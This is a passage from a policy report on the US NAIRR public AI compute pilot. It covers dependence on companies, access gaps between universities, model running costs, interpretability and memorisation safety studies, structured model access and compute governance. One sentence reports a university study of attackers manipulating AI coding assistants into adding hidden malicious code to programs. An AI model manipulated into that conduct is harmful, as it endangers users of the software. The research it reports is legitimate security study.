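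The pilot gives this argument some support. NSF awarded UC San Diego a grant to help researchers use their time on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud effectively, so public money is funding training on a private product. The Michigan chemistry team relied on NVIDIA's software package to move its work between clusters, which is convenient only if every cluster has NVIDIA chips.

Supporters of NAIRR share the concern about concentration but draw the opposite conclusion. Taufer and colleagues warn of overreliance on a few companies, so they want Congress to fund NAIRR fully. Without full funding, they argue, only a few organisations will be able to pursue new ideas, and outsiders will struggle to evaluate the companies' models. Academics already depend on companies. Participants at the NSF workshop described professors who spend a day or more a week in industry to use its data and machines, often without permission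 to publish that work.

The supporters' reply is convincing for government-funded computers but weaker for donated credits, which a company can withdraw or steer towards its own interests. In March 2025, more pilot projects used agency resources than company resources, so the pilot was not mainly a channel for company products. But publicly owned computers still depend on chip makers. NVIDIA's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and public centres buy them too. One alternative in the pilot is San Diego's Voyager system, which runs on processors from Intel's Habana division.

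Another way to reduce the dependence would be for universities and hospitals to contribute resources. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that they lend NAIRR their idle computers and train shared models without moving their data. He runs a project that develops this kind of technology, so he has a stake in the idea. Lending would add little to the total supply of GPUs if campus clusters are as busy as the Brown survey suggests.

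### Who benefits within academia

Shared computing can narrow the gap between universities and companies while leaving a wide gap among universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71 percent of users of NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer.

These figures predate NAIRR and should be compared with R1 universities' share of the country's researchers, which is large enough that they would have most of the users even under a perfectly fair system. By these figures, the average R1 user received only about 20 percent more time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from who applies and gets access, and larger allocations for small colleges would do little to correct it.

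Researchers at smaller institutions face several obstacles before they reach that point. Gil and Jha write that many participants' colleagues did not know that national resources existed or felt uncomfortable competing for them. Smaller universities rarely have staff who can coach applicants, and they have less money for the research itself. Allen and Taufer found that the median R1 university in states that have historically won little federal research funding spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, compared with $14.9 million in the rest of the country.

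NAIRR's quick Start-Up projects and classroom allocations make it easier to get started. A month on four H100 nodes would give the liberal arts professor with four desktop GPUs more than 100 times the computing speed. NSF's count of projects in all 50 states does not show how many such people the pilot has reached, because one project at a state's largest research university is enough for the state to be counted. A breakdown of users and GPU-hours by type of institution would show this.

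### The cost of running models

AI research now involves large costs beyond training models. Scientists increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, and pay for every token the agents process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, OpenAI's pledge to the NAIRR pilot would support about two researchers for one year.

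OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, and its staff have little reason to economise. Academics who paid for their own use would manage with much less. But even a tenth of OpenAI's usage would cost $60,000 a year per researcher, a serious expense for a university group.

NAIRR's GPU-hours help only with open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves because anyone may download the trained parameters. Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, the most common form of release. API users need credits instead of GPUs. The pilot has some credits from Microsoft and OpenAI, but the Task Force budgeted mainly for machines.

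Falling prices will make up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. Universities can therefore expect to afford today's agents before long, but by then the companies' researchers will be using better ones.

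## Can public compute serve AI safety research and compute governance?

NAIRR can support AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems reliable and keep them from causing harm. It can do this mainly for research on models that anyone may download. NAIRR is a much weaker tool for governing AI because its rules bind only the people who apply to use it.

### The changing priority of safety

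The NAIRR Task Force expected the programme to help with AI auditing, testing and evaluation, bias mitigation and AI safety. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, in 2024, gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" over other fields. This covered projects that tested AI systems, made models easier to interpret, protected them against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) or checked that they met safety guarantees.

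Only some of the NAIRR pilot's first 35 projects were about AI safety. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists work on the safety and security of language models alongside projects that map permafrost damage and identify farm pests.

Safety was no longer the leading subject in the second call, which opened in May 2024. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists five subject areas, one of which grouped safety with reliability, security and privacy. The other four covered health, infrastructure, manufacturing and the environment. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the first focus area combined AI for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security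 and trust". NSF now lists those three together as the last of NAIRR's four goals, after discovery, workforce and capacity.

NSF has not published the share of allocations that went to safety. The nearest substitute comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which used a random sample of grants to estimate that 10 to 15 percent of AI funding from NSF's computing directorate supported trustworthy AI between 2018 and 2022. That estimate predates the pilot and includes work on fairness and privacy, so it is weak evidence about NAIRR. The pilot's website lists each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, so a better estimate could be made by identifying the safety projects from their abstracts and adding up their hours.

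### Experiments inside large models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, so they need to see the numbers that pass through it as it runs. That is difficult with the largest open-weight models. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. Just holding them requires eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the typical academic in the Brown survey could use four GPUs.

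An ordinary supercomputer allocation solves only part of the problem, because each team must still load its own copy of the model and write code that splits it across machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, instead keeps a model running and lets many teams experiment on the same copy. It uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications with 456 H100s. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

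1. The researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, using a free software package called NNsight. The program specifies which of the model's internal values to read or change.
2. NNsight does not run the program at once. It records the requested steps, and the points in the model where they apply, in a file called an intervention graph and sends this to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine holds a slice of the parameters and receives the whole graph.
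4. The model processes the researcher's prompt, and NDIF carries out the requested steps at the right points in the calculation.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the team raised the activity of three neurons in a smaller Llama model and gave it the prompt "The truth is the". The change made the model produce words with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment like this shows that particular neurons affect the answer, which a researcher couldn't learn by chatting with the model.

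Few researchers were working on strong models when NDIF began. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Better open models were released during that period, so the team suspects that engineering obstacles held researchers back. Some researchers may simply have preferred small models because they are easier to understand, and a count of papers doesn't show which explanation is right. It is too early to say how far NDIF has changed this. In its two-year review of NAIRR, NSF described what NDIF "will provide" and gave no number of users or findings.

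### Experiments that require training

Other safety questions require researchers to train a model themselves. Language models memorise some of their training data, so a chatbot may reproduce a copyrighted passage or reveal someone's personal details. The cause is hard to establish from a finished model, because a sentence it repeats may have appeared many times in training or may just be easy to predict.

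Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used NAIRR computing for *Hubble*, a study that separated these causes by training models in pairs. In each pair, the standard model learned from English web text, while the perturbed model learned from the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. The team randomly chose whether each added text would appear 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and left some texts out for comparison. The additions came to about 80 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the smaller training set, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

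The eight core models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so a model was more likely to memorise a password that appeared once in a small set than once in a large one. The team also trained six models with the added texts inserted at different stages, and these models could forget a text that did not appear again later. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training set and placing it early in training.

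Dilution works only if the extra data doesn't contain more copies of the same sensitive text. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to commercial models, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as were used for the largest Hubble models. But the randomized design gives much better evidence about causes than observing a commercial model would.

Hubble also shows what a NAIRR allocation adds. Training the eight core models took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. That is about two months on four DGX nodes, or 16 months on four H100s, at the speed assumed in the earlier worked example. The team released the models, data and code, so other researchers can use them to test methods for removing information from a model or detecting whether a text was in its training data.

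NAIRR has also supported security research. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code to programs that looked normal. According to NSF, the team found a new kind of risk, in which attackers target the assistant itself and not just the software it writes.

### What compute cannot open

All this research relied on models whose parameters the researchers had. The questions a team can study depend on the kind of access it has, and compute provides only some of that access.

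| Access | What researchers can study | Can NAIRR provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| An API | A model's answers to chosen inputs | Yes, with credits from the company |
| Open weights | The model's internal workings, and what happens when they change | Yes, with GPUs |
| Open weights and training data | How particular data affected the model | Yes, most reliably if the team trains the model |
| A company's unreleased models and internal records | Risks before release, and how the company develops and uses its models | No |

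The last row matters most for judging the leading companies. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treat the secrecy of the best commercial models and the shortage of compute as separate obstacles. A university with unlimited GPU time could not examine a model that its developer keeps private, or check the company's own records on it.

### Should NAIRR supply trained models?

Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane proposed a partial solution in their 2022 GovAI article, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*. They argued that programmes such as NAIRR should give researchers access to trained models as well as compute. Researchers could use a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy, an arrangement known as structured access.

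Structured access to existing models could save safety researchers money. A team that wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice needs access to that model. Training a similar one would be far more expensive and might not answer the question. Structured access could also cover models too risky to release openly, because the host can limit what users do and cut off anyone who misuses the models.

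A normal commercial API doesn't expose the internal values that interpretability researchers need. The company can also change the model mid-study, which makes results hard to repeat. NDIF's design could solve the access problem by letting users experiment on a model's internals while the parameters stay on the host's machines. A company would still have to agree to host its model this way, and might refuse because someone who read enough of the internal values might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

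The pilot has adopted a limited version of the proposal through the model access that OpenAI and Anthropic donate. But a safety project that relies on donated services may have to stop if the donor stops providing them. A September 2025 list of the pilot's resources marked the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

Researchers may also lack independence from the companies whose models they study. Michael and Middelkoop explain that a committee with representatives of every resource provider matches successful proposals to resources. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. A team that wants OpenAI credits to look for flaws in OpenAI's models therefore can't count on keeping its plans from the company. NSF could fix this by buying some model access itself and letting researchers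 use it without identifying them to the company.

### Three ways to govern AI through compute

Compute governance is the use of control over, or knowledge of, computing power to influence how AI is developed. Compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms do. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, a supplier can deny them to a buyer, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three uses:

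- Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government might require companies to report large training runs or keep a register of advanced chips.
- Allocation means changing who has compute, and for what. A government can subsidise useful projects or restrict exports to a rival country.
- Enforcement means responding when someone breaks the rules. A regulator could fine a company or cut off its compute. Chips might one day have built-in limits that block certain uses, but Sastry and colleagues stress that these are unproven.

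NAIRR belongs under allocation, and Sastry and colleagues treat it as a typical example. It also offers a little visibility and enforcement, since NSF knows what NAIRR users are working on and can refuse or end an allocation, but that visibility doesn't extend beyond NAIRR's own users. A separate section of Executive Order 14110, which launched the pilot, applied to companies. Until President Trump revoked the order, it required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about 3,000 times the size of the month-long example on four DGX nodes.

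NSF can attach conditions to the compute it gives away. In September 2025 it limited the pilot to eligible users based in the United States, and some federal facilities also checked citizenship. At least two reviewers assessed each research proposal. Teams had to share results openly and report on progress.

The Task Force had wanted stricter conditions. All users would take yearly training in privacy and civil rights, and an ethics board would help set criteria for reviewing proposals. A public register would list each project's data, methods and expected results. These rules would give NSF real influence over a university lab that depends on NAIRR, but not over a company that trains models on its own chips, because it doesn't need to apply.

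### The objections

Some of NAIRR's work may add to the risks that safety researchers worry about. Methods that make a model more reliable usually make it more useful too, and NAIRR's first goal is to speed up AI and AI-powered discovery. Supporters can reply that this hardly affects the pace of AI because the leading companies have so much more compute. That is a good answer for general-purpose language models, but it doesn't cover smaller fields where a NAIRR allocation can match what companies use.

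Sastry and colleagues suggest favouring technologies that reduce risk, such as defences against cyberattacks, so that they are developed before dangerous technologies. NSF could do this when it chooses projects. At present, a proposal to make an AI system more capable can fit NAIRR's focus areas just as well as a proposal to make it safer.

Openness raises a related worry, since anyone can misuse a published model. A general language model from a NAIRR team would add little to the danger, because people can already download more capable ones. The risk is different for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, four DGX nodes would reach that threshold in about three months, compared with roughly 250 years for the general one.

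A large biology model isn't necessarily dangerous, and most would probably help medicine. But none of the six review criteria that Michael and Middelkoop list covers possible misuse of the results. The criteria are fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and the resource estimate. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly supervised funding has supported unjustifiably risky research in other sciences, even at nonprofit institutions. An extra check on the few largest biology projects would take little effort, and NSF could let those teams withhold a model's parameters while publishing their other findings.

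NAIRR's small size limits its use for governance more than its use for research. Allocation is "a blunt tool", as Sastry and colleagues put it, because officials must know in advance which projects will do good. A programme this small also can't steer the field by favouring one kind of project over another. It can still advance research on neglected questions, as Hubble did with about two months' worth of computing on four nodes.

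No change to NAIRR can give it control over the chips that companies own. Publicly funded researchers could still influence companies indirectly by finding problems and developing tests, but regulators or customers would have to demand that companies act on them. Governments that want to control the largest training runs need laws on reporting and enforcement, which NAIRR can't replace.

### Reserving compute for safety

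The UK has tied its public compute more closely to safety than the US has. Its AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the resource. Priority moves the institute up the queue but does not guarantee it a fixed share of the machines. NAIRR's goals and review criteria contain no similar promise to a government safety body, so safety researchers compete with all other applicants.

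The CREATE AI Act would not change that. Under the Senate version, NAIRR's two purposes are to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to develop AI skills in the American workforce. The bill does not single out safety, so it would let NSF make safety the first priority again, as it was in 2024, or drop it from the list of goals.
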